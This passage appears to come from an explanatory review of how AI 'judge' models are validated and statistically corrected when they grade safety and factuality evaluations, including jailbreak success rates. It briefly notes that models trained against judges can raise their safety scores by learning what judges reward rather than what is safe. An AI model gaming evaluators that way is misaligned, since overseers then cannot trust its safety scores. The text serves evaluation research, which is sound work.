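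Omar and colleagues developed a successor for datasets in which different people label different outputs. It takes three human labels for each output, replaces one with the judge's, and measures how far Krippendorff's alpha falls. The judge passes if the fall is reliably smaller than 10% of the humans' disagreement (one minus their alpha). Across 18 models and 20 datasets, judges passed in 71 of 201 pairings, or 35%. Choosing the best prompt for each judge raised this to 47%. Whether a judge passed depended mainly on the task, so a pass on one kind of grading is weak evidence that the judge would pass on another.

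One of the datasets also provides some of the best evidence that agreement can indicate accuracy. It consists of small photographs with known correct labels, and individual people labelled 94% of them correctly. Omar and colleagues tested 45 combinations of model and prompt. Eight of the nine that were at least as accurate as people passed the agreement test, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

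Human labels for safety are much less consistent. On DICES-350, a set of chatbot conversations rated for safety, the raters' alpha was only 0.20, compared with 0.88 for the photographs. Because the margin grows with disagreement, a judge could lower alpha by up to 0.08 on DICES-350 and still pass, but only by about 0.01 on the photographs. In simulations, a judge that answered at random began to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend the test only where alpha is at least 0.2, which DICES-350 barely meets.

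### RAND's comparison with expert graders

Dev and colleagues at the research organisation RAND compared AI graders with people who knew the subject. They tested five models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Haiku, using five ways of instructing the grader. They measured the average gap between the AI's score and the human reference score, as a percentage of the scale. The simplest method, a single prompt with the full rubric, generally did best, and GPT-4.1 was the strongest grader overall.

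| Test | Outputs graded | GPT-4.1's average error | Non-experts' average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| PERSUADE | 235 school essays | 13.4% | 15.9% |
| BioTAQ | 48 answers about biology | 12.0% | 18.7% |
| HarmBench | 596 responses to harmful requests | 9.8% | not measured |
| TwistDNA | 70 attempts by AI agents to order DNA | 3.8% | not measured |

The non-experts were three administrative assistants for the essays and three research assistants for the biology answers. After adjusting for differences between individual graders, Dev and colleagues found that GPT-4.1's error was 3 percentage points lower than the non-experts' on essays. On biology it was 1.5 points lower, too little to rule out chance. They estimate that GPT-4.1 cost less than a thousandth as much as the non-experts. They recommend using AI graders to replace or assist non-experts in large evaluations, but urge developers to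 first check their graders against experts in the subject.

For essays and biology, this supports the case for replacing non-expert graders, although three people per subject is a small comparison group. It doesn't support that case for harm, because the HarmBench comparison included no new human graders. Its reference score was the number of raters, from zero to three, who had called a response harmful. An average error of 9.8% could mean that GPT-4.1 was completely wrong on about one response in ten, or that it was off by one vote on about three in ten. These would be very different judges, and the average also doesn't show whether the errors were misses or false alarms.

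The prompt affected error rates as much as the model did. When Dev and colleagues had an AI rewrite the HarmBench rubric in more detail, GPT-4.1's average error rose from 9.8% to 43.6%. This supports the strict view that a new test is needed whenever the prompt changes.

### What agreement leaves open

A good agreement score shows that a judge was consistent with particular raters on particular outputs. It doesn't show whether the judge will stay consistent on new outputs, or whether the raters' labels capture harm. Even on the tested outputs, a judge that agrees with human raters as well as they agree with each other may be a poor substitute for them.

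Evaluators often use several human raters and take the majority verdict. If each of three raters is wrong on 20% of responses, independently of the others, the majority is wrong on only about 10%. A judge that is also wrong on 20% may be as good as any one rater, but running it three times won't help much if it repeats the same mistakes. To replace the whole panel, the judge would have to match the panel's accuracy, which is a stricter requirement than the one in Calderon and colleagues' test.

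Raters and judges can also make the same mistakes. If neither the raters nor the judge know enough chemistry to recognise a working recipe, they will agree that the response is harmless, and every measure of agreement will count this as a success. Omar and colleagues acknowledge that their test cannot detect shared errors. A study graded only by people would contain the same errors, which is a fair defence of replacing the raters with a judge, but those verdicts would still be wrong. Where harm depends on technical facts, evaluators can reduce the problem by recruiting experts, as RAND did for biology.

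Human raters can also change their labels to match the judge's. When raters on MT-Bench disagreed with GPT-4, Zheng and colleagues showed them its reasoning. The raters called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their own choice in 34%. Some may have noticed a real mistake, and others may have given way to a fluent explanation. Either way, agreement measured afterwards would be higher, so raters should label the outputs before they see the judge's verdict.

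The choice of raters also affects the result. On DICES-350, four models passed Omar and colleagues' test with their best prompts when the researchers drew labels from the whole pool of raters. When the researchers repeated the test within 13 groups defined by age, education, gender and race, only Gemma-3-12B passed in every group. The other three models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two versions of GPT-5.6, failed with Latinx raters.

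## The view that errors can be measured and corrected for

Most safety evaluations report a rate, such as the share of responses that are harmful, and a rate can be accurate even when many of the verdicts behind it are wrong. A scale that always reads two kilos too heavy is still useful if its user knows to subtract them. Statisticians apply the same reasoning to AI judges. A judge that errs often is still usable if evaluators know how often it errs in each direction and adjust the result. On this view, a judge with a false positive rate of 15%, three times PCAST's ceiling for court testimony, could still provide sound evidence about a target model.

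### From the observed rate to the true rate

Epidemiologists faced this problem long before AI evaluators did. A screening test misses some sick people and flags some healthy ones. Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, showed that this makes the share of positive tests a bad estimate of how common a disease is, and worked out how to correct it.

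Let t be the true share of harmful outputs, s the judge's sensitivity and f its false positive rate. The judge flags a share s of the harmful outputs and a share f of the harmless ones, so the observed rate of positive verdicts, r, is:

r = s × t + f × (1 − t)

Rearranging gives r − f = (s − f) × t, and therefore:

t = (r − f) / (s − f)

The numerator removes the flags that the judge would raise even if every output were harmless. Dividing by s − f then scales up the remainder, because each extra percentage point of real harm raises the observed rate by less than a point.

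Correcting for a judge's errors can raise or lower the measured rate. Said and Sani's judge has both error rates near 13%. If those rates hold for all 1,440 responses, correction raises the overall attack success rate from 64.8% to about 70% and lowers the rate for future-tense requests from 42.8% to about 40%. The raw rate is correct only when the true rate t equals f / (f + 1 − s), where f is the judge's false positive rate and s is its sensitivity. The judge overstates harm when t is below that value and understates it when t is above.

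If s equals f, the verdicts contain no information about the true rate, and the formula divides by zero. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues explain in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* that Rogan and Gladen argued a procedure should be called a test only if s is greater than f. The formula can also produce a negative rate when the judge flags fewer outputs than its false positive rate alone would predict. This may happen by chance in a small sample, or because the error rates were estimated from unsuitable data.

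Edwards and colleagues apply the correction to a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants, or 5.3%, tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. A separate validation study put the test's sensitivity at 94.1% and its specificity at 96.9%. Correcting for these error rates lowers the estimated prevalence to 2.4%. But the specificity was estimated from only 32 people without HIV, one of whom tested positive, and the standard error of the corrected estimate is 3.7 percentage points, which is larger than the estimate.

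### A worked example

AI evaluators run into the same difficulty when harm is rare. Suppose a judge flags 6% of 10,000 outputs. On a calibration set, it flags 10 of 200 harmless outputs and 180 of 200 harmful ones, so f is 5% and s is 90%. The corrected rate is:

t = (0.06 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.012, or 1.2%

The raw rate was about five times the true rate. Of the 600 outputs that the judge flagged, about 106 were harmful and 494 were false alarms. The judge also missed about 12 harmful outputs.

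The 1.2% estimate is very uncertain. Ten false alarms in 200 harmless outputs give a 95% confidence interval of 2.4% to 9.0% for the false positive rate. If the rate is 2.4%, the corrected share of harmful outputs is 4.1%. If it is 6% or more, false alarms alone could explain every flag, and the corrected share is zero. The data are therefore consistent with a harmful share anywhere from zero to about 4%. Grading a million outputs instead of 10,000 would barely reduce this uncertainty, because about 98% of the variance in the corrected estimate comes from the 200 harmless outputs in the calibration set.

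A common shortcut is to multiply the reported attack success rate by the judge's precision. *A Coin Flip for Safety* and *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) both do this, and in the second paper it cuts the rate from one classifier by about 16%. This adjustment removes false alarms but does not add back the harm that a judge misses, so it does not correct the main error of the LLM judges in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, which was missing harm.

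Precision depends on the base rate, so evaluators who use the shortcut must measure precision on outputs from the evaluation itself. In the worked example, precision is 95% on the calibration set but only 18% on the 10,000 outputs. Multiplying by 95% would leave the reported rate at 5.7%.

### Reporting the uncertainty

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapted the Rogan-Gladen formula to AI judges and added a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty about the judge. If n is the number of outputs graded, and the calibration set has m₀ harmless and m₁ harmful outputs, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately:

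[ r(1 − r)/n + (1 − t)² × f(1 − f)/m₀ + t² × s(1 − s)/m₁ ] / (s − f)²

The three terms in the square brackets are the uncertainties in the observed rate, the false positive rate and the sensitivity. Dividing by (s − f)² magnifies all three when the judge is weak. The method gives a range of 0 to 4.2% for the worked example, after small adjustments that make the interval more reliable in small samples.

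Evaluators can also use the formula to decide which outputs to label. When harm is rare, t² is tiny and (1 − t)² is close to 1, so labels on harmless outputs improve the estimate much more. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a small pilot set, with about ten outputs of each kind, and using the result to divide the remaining labels. In the worked example, their rule assigns labels to about 367 harmless and 33 harmful outputs instead of 200 of each. That would reduce the standard error from 1.8 to about 1.4 percentage points without adding labels.

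They tested the method in simulations with a judge that accepted 30% of wrong answers and rejected 10% of right ones. Each run had 1,000 graded answers and 200 calibration labels. Over 10,000 runs at each level of accuracy, the usual 95% interval around the raw score almost never contained the true accuracy, except at a few levels where the two kinds of error cancelled out. The corrected interval contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time.

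The correction brought the average error in six chatbots' win rates close to zero on votes from Chatbot Arena, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. The intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of trials, but their average widths ranged from 18 to 27 percentage points, too wide to separate two chatbots of similar quality.

The correction requires human labels, which evaluators could instead use to estimate the harm rate directly. Lee and colleagues calculated when adding the judge improves the estimate, assuming it can grade an unlimited number of outputs. If its sensitivity and specificity are equal and below about 85%, the human labels alone give a better estimate at every harm rate. At 90%, the corrected judge is better when the true rate is between 17% and 83%. For it to be better at a true rate of 1%, both measures must be about 99%. Said and Sani's judge, at about 87%, would be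 better only when the true rate is between roughly 31% and 69%. Their experts found 72% of responses harmful, which is just outside that range.

None of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough to beat human labels alone. Claude Opus 4.6 was among the closest, so newer models may well succeed. The result also depends on the task. On AlpacaEval, which measures how well models follow instructions, even GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

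### Testing against a safety limit

Sometimes a developer needs to decide whether the target model's failure rate is below an agreed limit more than it needs an estimate of the rate. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) turns the correction into a statistical test for making this decision. The test assumes that the model is unsafe, meaning that its failure rate is at or above the limit, and certifies the model only if the data provide strong evidence against that assumption. The evaluator chooses the acceptable risk of certifying an unsafe model, typically 5%.

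The procedure has three steps. In the worked example, with a limit of 5%, they go as follows:

1. Convert the limit into the rate at which the judge would flag a model exactly at the limit. This is f + (s − f) × 5%, or 9.25%.
2. Subtract a safety margin for chance variation, both in the 10,000 verdicts and in the estimates of s and f. The margin is 2.5 percentage points, which leaves a threshold of about 6.8%.
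3. Certify the model if the observed rate is below the threshold. The judge flagged 6%, so the model passes.

An evaluator who compared the raw 6% with the 5% limit would have failed this model. The test would not certify the model against a 4% limit, because the threshold would drop to about 5.9%, just below the raw 6%. A smaller calibration set would widen the margin and make the test stricter, so evaluators cannot make certification easier by labeling fewer examples.

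Feng and colleagues compared their judge-based test with a direct test that used only the human labels. Small language models had to classify toxic and hateful comments in two of the datasets, and the third contained chatbot responses rated for safety. All the methods kept the risk of certifying an unreliable model near 5%. The judge-based test approved more of the reliable models than the direct test did when the judge was good, but not when it was poor.

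An idealised version of the test that used the judge's exact error rates beat every practical method. Feng and colleagues call the difference the "Oracle Gap", which measures how much evaluators lose by estimating the error rates from a limited number of labels.

Feng and colleagues claim in their summary to control false certification in finite samples, but their theorem gives a weaker guarantee: it bounds the risk by the chosen 5% plus an error term that shrinks as the samples grow. They acknowledge that their approximations may lose precision when calibration sets are very small or failures are rare. Many safety evaluations are designed to find rare failures, for which exact methods, such as the upper-bound rule that PCAST's standard implies, are safer. Choosing between judges, like refining a rubric, also requires separate data, or the chosen judge's measured error rates will probably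 be too low.

### Prediction-powered inference

Another approach skips the judge's two error rates and measures only its average bias. Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced this method, called prediction-powered inference (PPI), in 2023. Evaluators draw a random sample of the target model's outputs, have people label them, and calculate how far the judge's rate on that sample is from the human rate. They then subtract the difference from the judge's rate on the full set:

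PPI estimate = judge's rate on all outputs − (judge's rate on the sample − human rate on the sample)

Suppose people label 400 random outputs from the worked example. On average, they will find 1.2% harmful and the judge will flag 6% of the same outputs, a bias of 4.8 percentage points. Subtracting that bias from the judge's 6% on the full set gives 1.2% again.

With a poor judge, this can be less precise than ignoring the judge altogether, because the estimate of the bias adds its own noise. A refinement called PPI++ starts from the human rate on the sample and adds only part of the judge's information:

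PPI++ estimate = human rate on the sample + λ × (judge's rate on all outputs − judge's rate on the sample)

If λ is 0, the judge has no influence, and if λ is 1, the result is ordinary PPI. Evaluators choose the λ that makes the estimate most precise. In the worked example the best value is about 0.17, so the judge gets little weight.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compared these methods mathematically and in simulations. They proved that in large samples PPI is more precise than the Rogan-Gladen correction, and that for yes-or-no verdicts PPI++ with the best λ is as precise as any method of this general kind can be. Their formulas give these approximate standard errors for the worked example:

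| Method | Human labels | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen | 200 harmless, 200 harmful | 1.8 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 400 random outputs | 1.3 |
| PPI | 400 random outputs | 1.1 |
| Human labels alone | 400 random outputs | 0.54 |
| PPI++ | 400 random outputs | 0.50 |

The figures are rough because a random sample of 400 would contain only about five harmful outputs, but their order is clear. The best use of the judge gives a slightly better estimate than the human labels alone, and the other uses make the estimate worse.

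PPI relies on the calibration set being a random sample of the outputs under evaluation. Lee and colleagues prefer the Rogan-Gladen formula because it still works when the calibration set contains a different share of harmful outputs, as long as the judge's sensitivity and false positive rate are the same in both sets. In a simulation where they varied the share of correct answers from 25% to 75% in the calibration set and kept it at 50% in the evaluation set, PPI became biased and their method did not. Evaluators should therefore generally use PPI++ if they can label a random sample of each new model's outputs. If they must reuse old labels, they need the Rogan-Gladen formula and good reason to believe that the judge's error rates haven't changed.

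### How many labels a judge can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that the small gain in the worked example is not an accident. They asked how many human labels any unbiased method, meaning one that is right on average, can save by using a judge. The answer depends on the correlation ρ between the judge's verdicts and the true labels. With unlimited free verdicts, the judge multiplies the value of each human label by at most:

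1 / (1 − ρ²)

They then showed that ρ² cannot exceed one half if the judge agrees with the true labels at least 50% of the time, but no more often than the target model's outputs are correct or safe. Under this condition, using the judge can at most halve the number of human labels an evaluation needs, for example from 1,000 to 500.

The condition describes testing a new model that is better than its judge. Dorner and colleagues are concerned with tasks where judging an answer is about as hard as producing it, but the mathematics compares only how often each model goes wrong. In a safety evaluation, the limit therefore applies whenever the judge errs at least as often as the target model misbehaves, however capable the judge is. The judge in the worked example errs on about 5% of outputs, while the target model produces harmful output 1.2% of the time. Here ρ² is about 0.15 and the factor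 is 1.18, so even with unlimited verdicts from the judge, 400 labels would be only as informative as about 470 labels without the judge.

Savings were also modest in practice when Dorner and colleagues used leading models of the time as judges on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and on MT-Bench. With yes-or-no verdicts, the savings factor stayed below two except when strong models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's confidence instead of a yes-or-no verdict helped somewhat, but the factor was still below two when Llama 3.1 405B judged the stronger Claude 3.5. High agreement doesn't guarantee any saving, because a judge can agree with the true labels 99% of the time and still have no correlation with them.

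One way around the limit is to use a judge that makes fewer mistakes than the target model. The factor can rise to four if the judge makes half as many mistakes, and to 20 if it makes a tenth as many. Such a judge is realistic where checking an answer is much easier than producing it, or where the target model often fails. A model under a successful attack may fail that often, but a well-behaved model answering ordinary requests usually won't.

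Evaluators can also accept a little bias in return for more precision, in which case the theorem no longer applies. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, which shares several authors with *Noisy but Valid*, estimates the true failure rate and the judge's error rates together from both the human labels and the judge-only verdicts. It keeps each error rate within a range that the human labels make plausible, so that a few unrepresentative labels cannot produce an absurd estimate.

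This reduced the mean squared error, which combines bias and random variation, by up to about 9% compared with methods that treat all outputs alike. A version that groups outputs by the judge's confidence, and lets error rates differ between groups, reduced it by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative. The gains were largest when labels were scarce. These methods still need a substantial set of human labels.

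### Comparing two models

Many evaluations compare two models to find out which is safer or more accurate. Measuring the judge's error rates once and applying them to both models halves the labelling, but Fiedler (2026) showed in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that it can lead evaluators to conclude with confidence that the worse model is better.

If both models share the same s and f, the f in the numerator cancels when one corrected rate is subtracted from the other:

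corrected difference = (r₁ − r₂) / (s − f)

As long as s is greater than f, the correction only magnifies the raw difference, so it cannot reverse a raw comparison that points the wrong way. A weaker judge has a smaller s − f (called Youden's J), which makes the magnification greater.

Fiedler tested this on maths and biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, graded answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and the answer key supplied the truth. The table gives Gemma 3's estimated lead over Qwen 2.5 in percentage points, so a negative number means that Qwen appears better:

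| | Maths, Mistral judge | Maths, Gemma judge | Biology, Mistral judge | Biology, Gemma judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True lead | +0.3 | +0.3 | +4.8 | +4.8 |
| Raw verdicts | −4.6 | −3.8 | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared error rates | −8.9 | −5.7 | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | −3.7 | −0.8 | −0.2 | −6.6 |
| PPI++, separate calibration | −0.9 | −0.8 | +14.9 | +13.7 |

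In biology, Gemma 3 was the better model, but both judges favoured Qwen. The shared correction made this error much larger, and the true gap was well outside its 95% intervals. Both judges were much better at grading Qwen's answers than Gemma 3's. Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma 3's. Dividing the raw gap of −12.7 by 0.38 gives almost exactly the reported corrected gap of −33.0.

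Using separate error rates removed the false confidence but left the Rogan-Gladen intervals too wide to be useful. With Mistral Large as the judge, the interval ran from −63.5 to +52.8. PPI++ estimated the direction correctly but overstated the lead, and with Mistral Large its interval excluded the true value. When J is close to zero, evaluators need a better judge or more human labels, because no formula can recover information missing from the verdicts.

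Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between the two values, with confidence intervals. A clear difference is a strong reason not to share error rates, but a small one doesn't prove that sharing is safe. In maths, the intervals for the difference included zero, yet the shared correction still gave Qwen a clear lead when there was practically none. Checking J also requires human labels for both models, which cancels much of the labelling work that sharing saves.

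This limits how far evaluators can rely on Lee and colleagues' finding that the Rogan-Gladen formula remains accurate when the target model's failure rate changes. Fiedler's two target models also differed in how easily the judges could recognise their failures, which makes the formula inaccurate.

### Single verdicts and changing error rates

A corrected rate can't be used to tell whether a particular output is harmful. In the worked example, the correction shows that roughly 106 of the 600 flagged outputs are harmful, but not which ones, nor which dozen or so harmful outputs the judge missed. That is acceptable if the evaluation only needs an average, but not if one working recipe for a weapon would be a reason to withhold the model, or if a filter uses the judge's verdict to block a response.

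Many tests of attacks count an attack as successful if the judge flags any one of its responses, so their results depend on single verdicts. *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged responses to each request instead of stopping at the first, since this makes it more likely that at least one is truly harmful. People can then read the flagged responses if the answer for a particular request matters.

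Correction also fails if the judge's error rates change between the calibration set and the evaluation. In the worked example, a false positive rate of 3% instead of 5% would nearly triple the corrected harm rate, to 3.4%. The confidence interval doesn't account for such a change, because it reflects only sampling error. If the judge raises more false alarms on one model's writing style than on another's, a larger calibration set from the wrong model will narrow the interval but leave the estimate wrong. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, for example, the judge raised far more false alarms once assistants used stored emails.

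The best protection is to measure the judge's error rates on a random sample from the evaluation itself. Edwards, Cole and colleagues (2023) found that estimates of how common a condition is have little bias if the validation data are a simple random sample of the target population, even when error rates differ between groups in that population. With any other kind of sample, researchers have to model those differences. For AI judges, this could mean measuring error rates separately for short and long responses, correcting the estimate for each group and then combining the results, as Lee and colleagues suggest.

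When harm is rare, a random sample contains too few harmful outputs to measure the judge's sensitivity well, so evaluators usually take harmful examples from elsewhere and assume that the judge recognises them equally often. That assumption matters less at low harm rates. If the judge's sensitivity in the worked example were 70% instead of 90%, the corrected rate would rise only from 1.2% to 1.5%. The false positive rate matters much more, and evaluators can measure it on the new model's outputs, nearly all of which are harmless.

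All of these methods treat the human label as correct. Lee and colleagues assume that raters agree or have a fixed way to settle disagreements, and Feng and colleagues warn that any bias in the human labels becomes part of the certificate. If a judge catches more errors than the raters do, as OpenAI concluded about one of its factuality graders, the formula will count some of the judge's correct verdicts as false alarms and make the score less accurate.

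## The view that harm and truth must be defined first

Tests on known cases, agreement scores and statistical corrections all compare a judge's verdicts with reference labels. Researchers who work with measurement theory, a branch of social science that studies how to measure abstract things such as democracy, argue that these labels mean little until evaluators define what the judge should detect. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) write in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that without a precise definition of success, "we cannot even meaningfully talk about the accuracy of a judge".

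Suppose a target model receives 100 harmful requests. It refuses 40, answers 35 with instructions too vague or mistaken to work, and answers 25 with instructions that would work. The judge flags all 60 answers as harmful, but none of the refusals. If "harmful" means complying with a harmful request, every verdict is correct. If it means giving usable help, the same verdicts wrongly flag 35 of 75 harmless responses, a false positive rate of 47%.

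Chouldechova and colleagues compare the judge with an "oracle", an imaginary adjudicator who always applies the intended definition correctly. Evaluators want to know what the oracle would decide, and the judge is an imperfect substitute. The judge's error rate is how often it disagrees with the oracle, so evaluators can't calculate it until they have said what the oracle would look for.

### From a concept to a score

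Both Chouldechova and colleagues and Chehbouni and colleagues build on a framework that Robert Adcock and David Collier published in 2001. It has four levels:

1. The background concept is everything people might mean by a word. "Harm" can mean danger, offence, unfairness or illegality.
2. The systematized concept is the definition that the evaluators adopt, such as "specific and correct instructions that would help an untrained person injure someone".
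3. The indicators are the procedure for scoring cases. In a safety evaluation, they include the test requests, the judge and its rubric.
4. The scores are the results, such as a harm rate of 6%.

Measurement theorists call choosing a definition "conceptualization" and turning it into a scoring procedure "operationalization". Doing one well cannot make up for a failure in the other. Comparing a judge's verdicts with expert labels can reveal that the judge doesn't recognise a working recipe. But if the definition leaves out encouragement to suicide, the evaluation will miss that serious harm even when the judge and the experts agree, because both are applying the same definition. Chouldechova and colleagues give the deliberately absurd example of a rule that a response is undesirable if it contains the word "hibiscus". A judge could apply that rule without error, and its verdicts would still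 be useless as evidence about safety.

A score is valid if it reflects the definition, and reliable if repeating the procedure gives the same result. A judge that makes the same mistake every time is reliable but not valid. "Construct validity" is the extent to which a procedure captures the intended concept, and Chehbouni and colleagues use a list of seven kinds of it from the researchers Jacobs and Wallach. For a safety judge, they correspond roughly to these questions:

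| Kind of validity | Question about the judge |
|---|---|
| Face | Do the scores look plausible? |
| Content | Do the rubric and test requests cover every part of the definition? |
| Convergent | Do the scores agree with other measures of the same concept, such as expert labels? |
| Discriminant | Do the scores partly reflect something else, such as whether the response contains a refusal? |
| Predictive | Do the scores predict related facts, such as incidents after release? |
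| Hypothesis | Do the scores fit what researchers already know about the concept? |
| Consequential | What happens when people act on the scores? |

Agreement with human raters is evidence only of convergent validity. An evaluation can have poor content validity even if its judge agrees with experts on every response. Chouldechova and colleagues found an example in a large comparison of jailbreaks, which are attacks meant to overcome a model's safety training. The comparison used 160 requests that were supposed to violate AI companies' policies, including one that asked how adult content creators manage their online presence. Of the ten requests about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues considered that complying would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for one, be borderline for seven and be clearly allowed for two. The original study had reported attack success rates above 80%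 in this category for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Even if the judge had correctly recognised every answer that complied, some of the answers counted as successes would have been permitted.

Evaluators also have to define what their rate counts. One study reported that its attack succeeded on 89% of requests, against 31% for a rival, but it took the best of 392 responses per request for its own attack and only one for the rival. Those rates would not be comparable even with a perfect judge. If each response has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 is 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues sent Llama 2 7B the 160 requests from the jailbreak comparison without any attack, 50 times each, using a setting that made its responses more random. At least one response succeeded for 83% of the requests, close to the 88% that the best attack achieved in the original study, which used a different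 judge.

### Four assumptions about AI judges

Chehbouni and colleagues use this framework to question the four usual reasons for using AI judges. The claim that judges can stand in for people depends on the quality of the human ratings and on whether people and judges received the same task. In SummEval, a widely used set of rated summaries, human raters scored fluency from 1 to 5 while looking at five summaries together, and their instructions defined fluency as well-written, grammatically correct sentences. Chehbouni and colleagues examined three studies that tested AI judges on SummEval. One used its own definition and a scale from 1 to 3. Another kept the original definition but labelled the bottom of the scale "disfluency", a term for a speech disorder. The third gave no definition. A correlation with the human ratings therefore meant something different in each study.

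Capable models can also apply their own criteria instead of the evaluators'. Chehbouni and colleagues cite research in which judges relied on their own interpretation of a criterion despite the prompt, and confused separate criteria such as fluency and relevance. Asking for a written rationale doesn't solve this. The studies of rationales that they reviewed checked whether the explanations were coherent or consistent, but not whether they reflected how the judge reached its verdict.

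Because AI judges scale easily, developers now use them in training as well as in testing. A model can then improve its safety score by learning what judges reward, which may differ from what is safe. Chehbouni and colleagues compare AI judges with Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, which researchers welcomed as cheap and scalable before the quality of its data declined. They also point to costs that evaluators don't pay, such as lost income for crowd workers and the energy that large models use.

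Those wider drawbacks have little to do with whether a verdict is correct, though they may be good reasons to use fewer AI judges. Flawed human ratings matter more for safety evaluations because they distort every error rate based on them.

### What evaluators should record

Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026), in *LLJ Cards*, turned this criticism into 45 questions for evaluators to answer, grouped into five "cards":

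| Card | Number of questions | What evaluators record, for example |
|---|---|---|
| Context | 9 | where the judge will be used, known risks, the intended audience and the evaluators' own background |
| Evaluation criteria | 9 | the definition, where the criteria came from, what they miss and whose values they embed |
| Prototyping | 9 | the models and prompts they tried, any hard cases they included and why they stopped adjusting |
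| Pipeline | 10 | the model version, date of access, settings, full prompt and method of calculating the score |
| Evaluation | 8 | evidence of validity, limitations and the harm that wrong results could cause |

Evaluators should define a concept before they choose a tool, so that they don't let the judge's abilities determine what they measure. They should also ask whether to evaluate the concept at all. Some researchers, for instance, have given language models psychological tests written for people without first working out what the trait being tested would mean in a model.

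If an evaluation leaves harm undefined, the raters decide what counts as harmful, and their views can bias the results. *LLJ Cards* cites a project that collected human preferences for "harmless" answers and deliberately left the word undefined to encourage diverse views. Later research found that such datasets still tend to reflect Western and majority perspectives.

The prototyping card adds a pilot study, in which evaluators test the judge on a small set of random and deliberately difficult cases and record whether they changed the criteria as a result. Readers need to know this because evaluators could keep adjusting a definition until the judge appeared accurate.

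*LLJ Cards* treats validity as a property of how people interpret scores in a particular context, so evaluators cannot assume that a judge validated for one task is valid for another. This agrees with the strict view that a new use requires a new test. But the cards set no pass mark, because the standard a judge must meet depends on the task. A completed card would specify what an error rate refers to, but completing one would not show that the rate is low.

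### Truth, falsehood and lying

Truth is often easier to define than harm, because evaluators can check many answers against facts, but they still have to choose a rule for what counts as true. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions, such as what happens to people who crack their knuckles a lot. It counts a claim as true only if it is literally true of the real world, so "Libras have friendly personalities" is false even if astrologers believe it. An answer is truthful if it avoids false claims. A model that replied "No comment" to every question would therefore be perfectly truthful, so Lin and colleagues also rated whether answers were informative. The best model they tested was truthful on 58% of the questions, but both truthful and informative on only 21%.

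*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) applies a different rule to opinions and recommendations, counting them as accurate if they are reasonable and widely held. Advice to visit Rome in spring could pass under that rule, even though it isn't clearly true or false in a literal sense.

Lin and colleagues also built an early AI judge of truthfulness by training a version of GPT-3 on about 22,400 answers marked true or false. To test it on unfamiliar models, they retrained it without one model family's answers and then had it judge those answers. They summarise its accuracy as 90% to 96%, but the full results include a low of 80% for GPT-3 with a prompt that produced long answers. The judge was less reliable on long or carefully qualified answers. For example, a person wrote that the ugly duckling in Hans Christian Andersen's fictional tale becomes a swan, and the judge marked the answer false. Its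 accuracy on answers written by a person was 89.5%, but 94% of those answers were true, so a judge that called every answer true would have done better.

The labels were open to dispute too. An outside reviewer disagreed with 7% of a sample of Lin and colleagues' reference answers. Lin and colleagues suspected that the reviewer had made some mistakes, but the disagreement rate was higher than the judge's best error rate, 4%.

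Newer studies report both kinds of error. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) introduced a grader called FactForm and tested it on 384 labelled answers to open-ended questions. FactForm rejected 8.2% of correct answers and accepted 7.3% of wrong ones. A simple yes-or-no LLM judge accepted 2.7% of wrong answers but rejected about 20% of correct ones. If 10% of a target model's answers were wrong, FactForm would mark about 17% as wrong and the yes-or-no judge about 28%.

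A grader may also measure something narrower than truth. VeriScore labels claims as supported or unsupported by evidence from the web. For *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), two people checked 300 of these claims. Where they agreed with each other, they confirmed 97% of the "supported" verdicts but only 65% of the "unsupported" ones. Even a correct "unsupported" verdict doesn't prove a claim is false, because the search may have missed the evidence.

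None of these graders detects lying. Lying means asserting something the speaker believes to be false, so an honest mistake is not a lie. Lin and colleagues counted "I don't know" as truthful even where the model "knows" the answer in some sense, and added that, given the state of research into models' inner workings in 2021, it would be hard to determine systematically what a model really knew. A reference label for lying needs evidence about both the world and what the target model believed. Even with an accurate judge, a rate of false statements does not measure dishonesty, and evaluators who present it that way are mistaken.

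### What counts as harmful

Most jailbreak studies treat refusal as safe and compliance as harmful, even when the instructions given are useless. That makes sense for testing whether an attack overcomes a model's refusals. To measure whether the model makes dangerous acts easier, evaluators should count only instructions that would work, and they need experts to identify them. StrongREJECT's grader comes closer to this by scoring how specific and convincing an answer is, but it can still give a high score to a convincing recipe that is wrong.

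How evaluators define success can change which attack looks strongest. Some attacks add nonsense characters to a request, which may lead the target model to give an invented or garbled answer. Chouldechova and colleagues cite evidence that common judges mistake some invented answers for successes. An attack that produces many useless answers could rank above one that produces fewer, usable answers if evaluators count compliance, but below it if they count usable help.

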